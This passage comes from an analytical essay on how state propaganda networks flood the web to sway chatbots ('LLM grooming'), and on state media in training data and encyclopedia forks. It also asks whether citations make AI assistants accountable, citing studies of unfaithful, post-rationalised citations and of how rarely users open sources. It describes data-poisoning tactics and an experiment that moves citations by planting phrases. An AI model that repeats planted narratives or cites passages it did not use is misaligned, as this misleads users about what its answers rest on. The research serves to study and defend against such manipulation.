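One explanation is deliberate flooding. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argue that the network publishes false stories in bulk to influence chatbots rather than human readers. They estimate that it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. They also quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told a conference of Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls the tactic "LLM grooming" and defines it as the mass production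 and duplication of false narratives online (quoted in Mind Matters, *AI researchers*).

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked each chatbot about each story with a neutral question, a question that assumed the story was true, and a request from someone who wanted to spread it. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, 33.5% of the 450 answers repeated the false story, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither clearly. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian news site, reports that seven of the ten chatbots cited the network's pages directly.

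The competing explanation is that chatbots use such pages when they find nothing better. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) with 13 questions. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three were about claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely followed specific stories found only on the network's sites. On 22 April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, collecting 416 answers.

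Of the answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. Of those 34, 14 were answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were answers to questions modelled on the network's own stories. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited the network. If flooding worked well by itself, some of them should have.

This is reasonable evidence that obscure questions are riskier, but it does not show why. Alyukov and colleagues did not measure how many reliable pages existed on each subject. Their five specific questions also resembled the network's stories in names and details, so a search engine might have ranked those stories highly even if reliable pages were available.

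Data voids also do not explain most of the false answers in the study. Nearly all the links to the network came from Copilot, which must have cited it in almost a third of its answers, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four of those 21 used one of the network's pages as support. The other 17 may have relied on different websites or on what the model had learned in training, or the model may have invented the support, which Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule out.

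The two studies' results, 33.5% and 5%, are not directly comparable. NewsGuard included requests from users who wanted disinformation, which were more likely to elicit it. Its researcher McKenzie Sadeghi told DW that the neutral and leading questions also produced falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its rules for classifying answers. They also say it counted some answers as repeating a claim when the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's published results have a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders cannot check how it sorted the answers.

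The two explanations, grooming and data voids, are compatible. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) defines grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Riddle, a site about Russian politics, argues that the study of data voids does not contradict the broader trend NewsGuard found. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whereas a campaign aimed at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. That is a good argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some data voids by accident, with the same effect on a chatbot's answers.

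A later test of a wider range of state propaganda had more encouraging results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025. In mid-July, they asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each story. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, even if they contained useful warnings.

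NPR also compared AI answers with ordinary search results. It counted an AI answer as a failure if it did nothing to challenge the false story, and a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as the search engines listed them.

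Google objected that such questions are rare and do not represent normal use. Microsoft said its answers were based on search results, and after NPR shared the questions Bing had failed, Bing stopped showing a summary for them. NPR's choice of stories may also have made the chatbots look more reliable than they are, because NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of them.

The results cannot show whether chatbots improved after 2025, since the stories, questions and scoring had all changed. They do provide some evidence that sources matter, because Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools are more often inaccurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Flooding increases the number of questionable sources, and a data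 void is a shortage of reliable ones, so this finding supports both explanations.

### Text learned in training

Citation counts cannot show what a model learned from a website in training, because the model may repeat a claim without searching or giving a link. Blocking the website after training does not remove what the model learned.

In an early experiment, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained word embeddings on Baidu Baike and on the Chinese Wikipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite this work in explaining why Ruwiki matters for AI. A word embedding is a vector that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it. If a text often mentions democracy alongside chaos, the vectors for those two words end up close together. Yang and Roberts found that the Baidu embeddings associated concepts such as democracy with more negative words than the Wikipedia embeddings did. Censorship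 may not explain the whole difference, because the two encyclopedias also have different authors and cover different subjects.

Both researchers later worked on *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combines six studies, several of them about China. The team found that open collections of training text contained material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models were more favourable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom.

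The further-training experiment is the strongest evidence of cause, because the researchers chose the text themselves. But it does not show how much the same text affects a commercial model, whose developer mixes that text with far more material. The difference between Chinese and English answers could partly reflect what ordinary people write in each language, and the comparison across countries shows only a correlation. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site, the researchers acknowledge that no single study proves their claim but argue that the studies together are compelling.

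The tests of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the study's authors, later gave newer models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media, and they completed the phrases substantially more often than the older models had. This shows that newer models have memorised more of the wording, but a model can complete a slogan without presenting it as true.

Such material is a small part of most training data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* searched a large public collection of web text for state media, including independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In English, government-controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but state media's share of all English pages fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. Government-controlled outlets therefore grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages.

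The sharp rise after 2024 came mainly from independent outlets blocking crawlers. The researchers also applied 2025 classifications to earlier years, although some outlets, such as Voice of America, had only just moved into the controlled category. With 2022 classifications, the rise is from 33% to 82%.

State media's share is much higher in some smaller languages. State media supplied 17.8% of all pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and nearly 60% of those pages in each language came from government-controlled outlets. A model trained on this collection would therefore get about a tenth of its Uyghur pages from government-controlled outlets. State media of all kinds made up only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese.

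Developers can filter such text out of training data. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026) did this for a model covering 34 European languages, blocking websites that European authorities had banned for propaganda. They sorted the remaining Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. Deleting whole subjects also discards accurate Russian writing about the war, which leaves the model with less information to counter a slanted passage it retrieves later.

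### Plans to train on rewritten encyclopedias

Trokhymovych and colleagues report that Ruwiki's founder has announced a plan to train language models on its text. What a model learns from a fork may depend on how the model's developer removes duplicates. Bergmanis and colleagues used a program that splits each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences. The program treats a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its sequences have already appeared, and drops a document if more than half of its paragraphs are duplicates.

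Suppose a Ruwiki editor changes "Ukraine" to "Russia" in a 60-word paragraph. The paragraph has 56 five-word sequences, and the change affects at most five of them. The other 51, or 91%, match Wikipedia's version, so the program treats the paragraph as a duplicate. It keeps whichever article comes first in the collection and drops the other. If Ruwiki's comes first, the model learns only that the place is in Russia. The order of the files could determine which version the model learns, without the developer choosing either.

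In June 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use Grok to rewrite all human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and would then retrain Grok on the result. Grokipedia, which opened four months later, is a public example of such a rewrite. Readers can still compare its articles with Wikipedia's, but a model trained only on the rewritten text would have no record of any true statement that Grok had deleted as an error.

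## The argument that showing sources makes a system accountable

When reporters found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia, OpenAI replied that users can see the sources and judge them for themselves. Others go further and argue that showing sources makes an AI system accountable.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complains that the word "accountability" is so popular that it has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposes defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

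A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. When Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, faced allegations of nepotism and corruption, the forums included a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice. The bad publicity was itself a consequence. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

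Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a very similar definition to AI and concludes that people too often cannot question a system, discuss its conduct or sanction it. But sanctioning software makes little sense because, as Bryson (2021) points out in *two minute statement on just ai*, designers can easily build an artefact that ignores any penalty. Responsibility therefore has to rest with people and their institutions. For a retrieval system, the actor is the company or public body that runs it, and that actor's conduct includes choosing the sources.

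Several other organisations may have shaped a slanted answer, including the encyclopedia's publisher, the search engine and the maker of the model. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. One solution is to hold a whole organisation responsible without first working out which of its staff did what. Similarly, an assistant's operator could answer for everything the assistant tells users, and raise the problem with its suppliers afterwards.

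Accountability differs from three things that people often confuse with it:

- **Transparency** means that information is available. Bovens considers it a prerequisite for accountability but not enough, because no particular forum has to examine the information. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a study of the Canadian government's AI register, which found that the register made systems visible but gave people no way to contest them.
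- **Traceability** means that someone can follow a statement back to its source. A correct citation makes one statement traceable.
- **Trust** means relying on someone without proof. As the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) puts it in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from a series of BBC lectures, people who have guarantees don't need trust. Users can trust an assistant whose operator answers to nobody.

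### Four kinds of disclosure

"Showing sources" can also mean several things. An assistant might answer that Crimea belongs to Russia and cite a Ruwiki article that an editor adapted from Wikipedia.

| What the operator discloses | What an outsider could learn |
|---|---|
| The documents cited | The answer links to a Ruwiki article |
| The corpus searched | Whether the system could have retrieved Wikipedia's article |
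| The ranking rules | Why Ruwiki's article ranked higher, if the corpus contained both |
| The source's edit history | That an editor replaced "Ukraine" with "Russia", and when |

Most assistants that show sources disclose only the documents they cite. *Position* (2026), a paper on how companies try to influence AI answers, argues that this is not enough for users to contest the sources' influence. Users can open the links, but they cannot ask why those sources dominate if they never see the alternatives.

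Citations don't show which sources a system's developers excluded. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) describe an early OpenAI system from which they removed all Reddit and Quora search results, so that the model could not copy answers from those sites. They had a good reason and explained it in an appendix, but readers could not have learned of the exclusion from the citations in the model's answers.

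An assistant may refer to "an official report" without identifying it, so its answer discloses less than it appears to. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines how users scrutinise chatbot answers, recommends that auditors count such claims separately from sources a user can open. If the two were counted together, a company could improve its transparency score by having its model mention experts more often.

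### Who makes the argument

Nakano and colleagues trained GPT-3 to search the web, save passages as it browsed, and cite them in its answer. They wanted the citations mainly to help the people who rated answers during training. Raters can judge whether a passage supports a technical claim much more easily than they can judge the claim from scratch, and they are more likely to agree. Users could also follow up the cited passages.

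*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that showed an exact quotation beside each answer. This made checking quicker still, because readers did not have to search a whole web page for the relevant sentence. Raters found 80% of its answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported by the quotation.

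Neither team promised accountability. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that a quotation showed why the model gave its answer, and their system accepted documents from any website. They also warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false. WebGPT once answered, based on an unreliable source, that people can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

Huang and Chang (2023), in *Citation*, describe citations on the web as anchors for accountability and credit, and argue that without them it is hard to hold anyone accountable when a model produces harmful text. They want models to cite text learned in training as well, although they acknowledge that this is technically difficult.

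One of Huang and Chang's examples shows how citations could weaken accountability. A model generates the claim that women are better suited than men to caregiving, and Huang and Chang add a citation so that readers don't mistake this for the model's own opinion. Readers learn where the claim came from, but the operator can also blame someone else for an answer that its own system selected and delivered.

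News publishers and public broadcasters ask AI companies to name and link to the reporting behind an answer. They want credit, visitors and often payment, and they want to protect their reputations when an assistant misreports their work. The Wikimedia Foundation also asks for attribution, arguing that people need to know where information comes from and that Wikipedia will find fewer volunteers and donors if fewer people visit it.

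### The argument in five premises

To get from citations to accountability, these arguments need some or all of the following premises:

1. The citation shows what the answer rests on.
2. Readers look at it.
3. They can recognise a slanted source.
4. Someone can object and get an answer.
5. The correction reaches later answers.

Premises 1 to 3 concern information, so they could all be true even if the system's operator ignored every complaint. Premise 4 adds a forum that can ask questions. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), a person affected by an important AI-backed decision should have an accessible way to challenge it, a prompt review by an impartial forum, and an explanation and remedy that make sense to them. A thumbs-down button provides at most the first of these.

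The consequence in premise 5 is a correction. A fine or public embarrassment would also count under Bovens's definition, but the next user needs the correction, because a company could pay a fine and leave the answer unchanged.

| Advocate | Aim | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues; Menick and colleagues | Help raters and users check claims | 2, and 3 for judging whether a supported claim is true |
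| OpenAI, on ChatGPT's citations | Let users judge sources themselves | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Huang and Chang | Make models accountable | All five |
| Publishers and broadcasters | Credit and visitors | 1 for credit, 2 for visitors |
| The same, when an assistant misreports them | Correction | 4 and 5 |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Informed readers, new volunteers and donors | 1 and 2 |

WebGPT and GopherCite do not need premise 1 in its full form. Their purpose requires only citation correctness, meaning that the cited passage supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. Premise 1 also requires citation faithfulness, meaning that the model actually used the passage.

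Premises 2 and 3 may not have to be true of ordinary readers, because researchers or journalists could check sources on the public's behalf. Bovens gives the example of school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands, who publish their reports online. There was little evidence that many parents acted on the detailed reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

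The comparison with schools has a weakness, because everyone who opens a school's report sees the same document, while an assistant writes a separate answer for each user that outsiders do not see. To check the answers, outsiders have to ask their own questions or wait for someone to complain.

Waiting for complaints works badly on obscure subjects. Suppose, for illustration, that one user in 100 opens the cited page, one in 50 of those recognises the slant, and one in 20 of those reports it. That makes one report for every 100,000 users. The operator can expect ten reports if a million people ask about a famous battle, but has only about a 1 in 500 chance of getting even one if 200 people ask about a village council. Reporters found ChatGPT citing Grokipedia on obscure subjects.

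The few people who check sources also need a way to make the operator respond. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats people who challenge AI systems through complaints, lawsuits, the press and public campaigns as forums in Bovens's sense. The organisations they challenge may accept their demands, resist them or find a way around them. A lawsuit can compel an answer, but a campaign usually has to rely on bad publicity, which counts as a consequence only if it could harm the organisation.

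### Does seeing lead to accountability?

Critics of transparency disputed this argument long before AI assistants cited web pages. O'Neill observed that British institutions had published more and more about their performance while reports of public mistrust grew. O'Neill argued that the main threat to trust is deception, which publishing more information does not necessarily reduce. Publication may even encourage deception, because people who know that everything they write will be made public may "massage the truth".

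C. Thi Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022) develops this objection for work that only experts fully understand. Experts who have to justify themselves to the public may hide their actual reasons and invent others. Similarly, a model trained to cite sources could produce citations that look respectable but mislead. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their method rewards references that raters will find convincing, even if those references do not fairly represent the evidence.

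The best reply comes from O'Neill's own work. In the lectures, O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a particular claim to a particular source and do some checking. A link beside a sentence helps them do this, while a mass of published data may not. According to First of the Month's *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, O'Neill's later book argues that communication must be accessible, intelligible and open to assessment. In a review of the book, Ugur Aytac explains that people who don't know where a message came from cannot check its author's credentials or conflicts of interest. A user who sees that an answer came from Ruwiki can at least find out who runs Ruwiki.

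This reply defends citations as an aid to checking. O'Neill does not count citing a favourite website as checking, nor finding several sources that agree, since reading extra copies of a newspaper makes its stories no more credible. Three matching citations may therefore amount to one source if the sites copied the same text. O'Neill would have institutions report to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence, which favours expert checking over leaving the work to each user.

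In *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, the political scientist Jonathan Fox examines the idea that sunlight is the best disinfectant and looks for missing links between transparency and accountability. Fox had earlier distinguished "clear" transparency, which reveals how an institution behaves, from "fuzzy" transparency, which does not. Fox also separated "soft" accountability, where an institution has to answer for its actions, from "hard" accountability, where it can face sanctions or have to pay compensation. By these standards, a list of links without the corpus or ranking rules is rather fuzzy, and publishing the corpus and rules too would still not oblige the operator to answer to anyone.

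A defender of citations can reply that accountability often requires transparency. Zúñiga (2018), in *Does more transparency improve accountability?*, a review of evidence for anti-corruption workers, reports that empirical studies found transparency to be a precondition for accountability in some cases. This is a good reason to demand citations, since a critic who cannot tell which encyclopedia an assistant used will struggle to complain about the choice. But it does not answer Fox's objection that transparency is not sufficient for accountability.

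*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency as a way of governing algorithms. Three are especially relevant to retrieval. Exposing an organisation's conduct achieves little if the organisation can't be shamed. Transparency relies on individuals to find, understand and act on information by themselves. And a description of a changing system captures only one moment. The cited article and the assistant's index, ranking and model may all have changed between an answer and a complaint about it. Ananny and Crawford therefore want critics to study how the parts of a system and the people around it work together, not just to look inside one part.

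Bryson's statement suggests an answer to the problem of time, since people can design digital systems to record every action. For each answer, an operator could store the query, the retrieved passages with their version numbers and scores, the prompt, and the model version. An investigator could then reconstruct much of what happened, including which passages the system retrieved but did not cite. Such logs would contain users' questions, so they would be more suitable for an auditor than for the public.

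Records help hold a system accountable only if someone has the authority to demand them and the skill to read them. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. These objections don't justify hiding sources, but together they show that premise 4 depends on an institution, not just a better interface.

### Two test cases

A hypothetical assistant could be transparent without being accountable. It answers only from a state encyclopedia and cites the exact version of each article. Its operator publishes the corpus and the ranking rules, and every article has a public edit history. But the operator has no duty to reply to users, and no court, regulator or other independent body can act on their complaints.

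The assistant is about as transparent as its users could ask, but its operator is not accountable to them. They can stop using it, which may cost the operator money, but leaving does not entitle them to an explanation. The operator may still be fully accountable to the government. If a ministry can demand to know why the assistant called a war an "invasion", judge the reply and impose a fine, the relationship meets every part of Bovens's definition. Calling a system accountable is therefore uninformative unless one also says to whom.

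Suppose another assistant cites nothing, but its operator corrects every reported error within a day. Many users would prefer it, and premise 5 is true of it. If the operator makes these corrections only because it chooses to, the assistant is responsive, which Bovens distinguishes from accountable. The operator does not have to justify the original answer and could end the policy without answering to any forum.

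An operator that showed users no citations would still be accountable if it had to explain its errors to an independent complaints body that could order corrections or publish criticism. That body would probably need confidential access to the sources the system retrieved, especially to investigate a pattern of slant.

Even then, the complaints body would hear mostly about errors that users can notice. If this assistant relied on the invented encyclopedia that defends the police in Arden, every sentence in its answer could be true, and users would have no error to report. Users of the assistant that uses the state encyclopedia could find the omission by comparing the cited article with another account, but nobody would have to respond to them.

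## Whether citations show what an answer rests on, and whether readers check them

A link alone cannot establish the first premise of the argument for accountability, that the answer rests on the linked page. An assistant may name Berlin as the capital of Germany and link to a page that gives the same fact without having used the page, because its language model almost certainly learned the fact in training. The user sees the same sentence and link either way.

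### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* to distinguish citation correctness from citation faithfulness, which earlier work had often confused. They define a faithful citation as a correct one whose document also helped produce the statement.

Suppose the system retrieves two passages. The first contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the second praises Berlin's night-life.

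| What the model does | Passage cited | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the answer from the first passage | First | Yes | Yes |
| Remembers the answer, then finds that the first passage agrees | First | Yes | No |
| Remembers the answer, then finds the word "Berlin" in the second passage | Second | No | No |

A reader who opens the cited passage can catch the mistake in the last row, but cannot tell the first two rows apart.

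Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting pages. Others retrieve passages, write an answer without citations, and then run a second search for something to cite. Faithful citation is at least possible in systems that write the citations along with the text.

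A correct but unfaithful citation is good enough for someone who only wants evidence for a claim, but it misleads someone who wants to know why the assistant gave that answer. For example, if a model learned from Ruwiki's text in training that a Ukrainian bay lies in Russia, it might cite a Russian ministry's page for the claim. An operator who blocked that page would probably get the same answer with a different link.

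### Moving a citation with four words

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase from a statement it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked again. If the model cites the passages it uses, adding the phrase should not make it cite that passage.

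The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random article. The rate was 57% for passages that the system had judged relevant but the model had not cited, and 55% for passages the model had already cited for something else. These rates measure how often one model cited a passage altered for the test, which is different from the share of unfaithful citations in ordinary answers. The paper's summary nevertheless uses the highest rate to claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful.

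*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, September 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article on the actor. They then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto a plot summary of an old Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still among the documents it was given.

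Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original lacked. They worked out how often the model would cite each passage without the pasted words, and subtracted that from the rate with them. This exposed a flaw in the version of the test that pasted the words into passages the model had already cited for something else. The model cited those passages in 79% to 90% of cases with the pasted words, but in every case without them, because the researchers had picked passages it was already citing. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% may have the same problem.

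The version with relevant but uncited passages does not have this flaw, because the model initially never cites them for the statement in question.

| Question set | Source of passages | Cited statements tested | Citation moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 371 | 14.0% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 433 | 14.8% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 864 | 2.9% |

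Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the sets, but the third is closer to one in eleven.

The control subtracts nothing here, so it does not explain why these rates are so far below 57%. Part of the difference comes from stricter counting. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer, the first rate rose from 14.0% to 17.8%. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only in place of the genuine one. Command R+ could attach several citations to a phrase, and may often have added the altered passage while keeping the genuine one, which is a smaller fault.

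The rate of unfaithful citation in normal use could be higher or lower than one in seven. Fewer citations would be unfaithful if nobody had planted words to attract them, but the test misses cases where a model answers from memory and keeps citing a passage that happens to agree. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that a model told to answer only from the passages might cite the altered one to follow that instruction, because it now contains some of the answer's words. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

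### Better answers did not bring better citations

Khan and Bhuyan found that training a Qwen model to search did not make its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents that other researchers had made from the model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded final answers matching a reference answer. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original model, and the third, R-Search, did worse by 3 percentage points on the questions about web pages.

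The likely reason is that the reward never depended on the citation, so an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage received full marks. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points or more, so a small improvement is still possible. The study also gave the agents five fixed passages, although they had trained by running their own searches, and they might cite differently when they choose what to read.

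van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model to see how it decides to cite. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question with two different documents, one relevant and one not. They then copied parts of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other, and measured whether this made it more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

When the model was asked for the capital of Uganda, it matched the name "Uganda" in the question with the same name in the document, and this strongly affected whether it cited the document. The internal state at the point where the model produced the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive influences, although one would expect it to be if the model cited the document because it had used it. When the researchers amplified the parts involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left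 out, and its answers barely changed. Citing may therefore be partly separate from answering and rely on shortcuts such as matching names.

This finding comes from one small model that mostly read a single document at a time. van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced the answer itself, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

If models do cite passages because their names and phrases match the answer, a model given both Wikipedia's article and a fork's nearly identical version could take an altered detail from the fork and cite Wikipedia. None of these experiments used near-identical passages, so how often this happens is unknown.

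### How often people open a source

Even a faithful citation helps only readers who look at it. The best evidence on ordinary behaviour is a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a month of web browsing by 900 American adults. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
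|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | Not applicable |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

Chapekis and colleagues found that about one user in 100 opens the cited page, which is the rate assumed in the illustration of complaints about slanted answers. The lower rate of clicks on ordinary results persisted after they allowed for differences between people and types of query. But the study was observational, so it does not prove that the overviews caused people to stop reading.

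The 1% may be slightly too low. The browsing took place in March 2025, but the researchers collected the search pages in April, when some overviews may have cited different sources. They also counted only the first three links in each overview. On a phone, the sources were sometimes hidden until the user tapped "Show more". Google may have changed the layout since then. Someone who asks a chatbot a long question may also behave differently from someone who looks up a film's running time.

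In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) watched people use nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. ChatGPT's references got the most attention. Participants hovered over about 22% of them and clicked about 12%. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer, so participants would have opened roughly one source per answer.

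That is far more checking than Pew recorded, but the study had only 12 participants, all undergraduates, and the researchers had asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate. Despite this instruction, the participants ignored most of the references and were still satisfied, mostly rating the chatbots above 4 out of 5. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references the researchers had graded as less accurate.

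### What people say they do

People describe themselves as much more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly. In it, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time but not always, and only 39 people said they never did. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, reports that 75% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer said they check at least sometimes.

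These figures are compatible with a click rate of 1%, because the surveys count people and the browsing study counts visits to pages. Suppose that 100 people each see 100 AI answers in a month. If 75 of them each open a source for two answers and the others never do, then 75% can say that they sometimes check, but they opened sources for only 150 of 10,000 answers, or 1.5%.

People also check answers in ways that a count of clicks on citations misses. The most common method in Warren and colleagues' survey was looking up more information online; reviewing the chatbot's sources was less common. Pew would have recorded this as another search or a click on an ordinary result. Respondents may also exaggerate how much they check, since checking sounds responsible.

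Many people think checking is not worth the trouble. Some told Kelley and colleagues that they used AI only for unimportant things, and others said they had come to trust it. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." That reasoning makes sense for a recipe, and it may explain some of the low click rate for AI Overviews.

How people decide when to check is a bigger problem when sources are slanted. About 11% of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Most readers have no cause to suspect an answer that leaves out the reason for a sanction or places an unfamiliar bay in the wrong country.

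A reader who searches elsewhere may be better protected than one who clicks on the citation, because the cited page will usually confirm the answer, while a new search might turn up an account that contradicts it. Searching elsewhere does not support the argument that citations create accountability, because the reader could do it just as well without a citation.

### Would readers recognise a slanted encyclopedia?

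Researchers do not appear to have tested directly whether readers can recognise a partisan encyclopedia, or one that imitates Wikipedia. An experiment could give some people a Wikipedia passage and others a fork's version, with and without the site's name, and ask how neutral the passage is. For now, the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight young AI users about how they judge sources. The users named news organisations, government websites and academic papers as credible, and relied on reputation and long use. A fork that has Wikipedia's layout and tone and cites many government websites does fairly well by these standards.

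Readers may not be able to recognize a fork from its wording either. Triedman and Mantzarlis warn that their method of comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia can miss a single changed word, or a switch from active to passive voice, that alters how a reader understands an event. A reader who follows a citation doesn't even have the second text for comparison.

An experiment by Warren and colleagues suggests that people struggle to notice even plain errors. They showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The wrong answers advised watering a snake plant every day, got a simple calculation wrong, or gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of the wrong answers at 3.63 on average and the right ones at 3.78. When the researchers revealed which answers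 were wrong, trust in those answers fell sharply, so participants cared about accuracy but had not noticed the errors. However, they had no way to open a source or look anything up.

### Do citations raise trust whatever their quality?

If readers seldom open sources, a citation may influence them mainly by its presence. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes from users of a public website. Users asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and voted for the one they preferred. They tended to prefer answers with more citations.

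For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model judge whether each cited page supported its claim. They then estimated how strongly the number of citations of each kind went with winning the vote. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. A coefficient *b* corresponds to a winning chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*)) between two otherwise equal answers that differ by one unit on the study's scale:

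- One unit more of supporting citations gives a 57.1% chance of winning.
- One unit more of irrelevant citations gives a 56.8% chance.

Users therefore seem to have favored answers for irrelevant citations almost as much as for useful ones. The study is correlational, so users may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons, and preferring an answer is not quite the same as trusting it.

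Users were also slightly less likely to prefer answers that cited Wikipedia, and slightly more likely to prefer those that cited blogs or social media. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or out of date for a question about news. The preference therefore doesn't show that users distrust Wikipedia's neutrality.

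Warren and colleagues found a weaker effect. Adding source icons to a chatbot's answer did not significantly change how accurate people thought it was and had small effects on trust. Their participants each saw a single answer, whereas Search Arena's users compared two side by side, which makes a difference in citations easier to notice. Together, the studies suggest that citations can make an answer more appealing without showing that it is well supported. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

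Opening the source does help readers check an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a different AI system's explanation of whether the answer was right.

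| Help provided | Seconds per answer | Answers judged correctly | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
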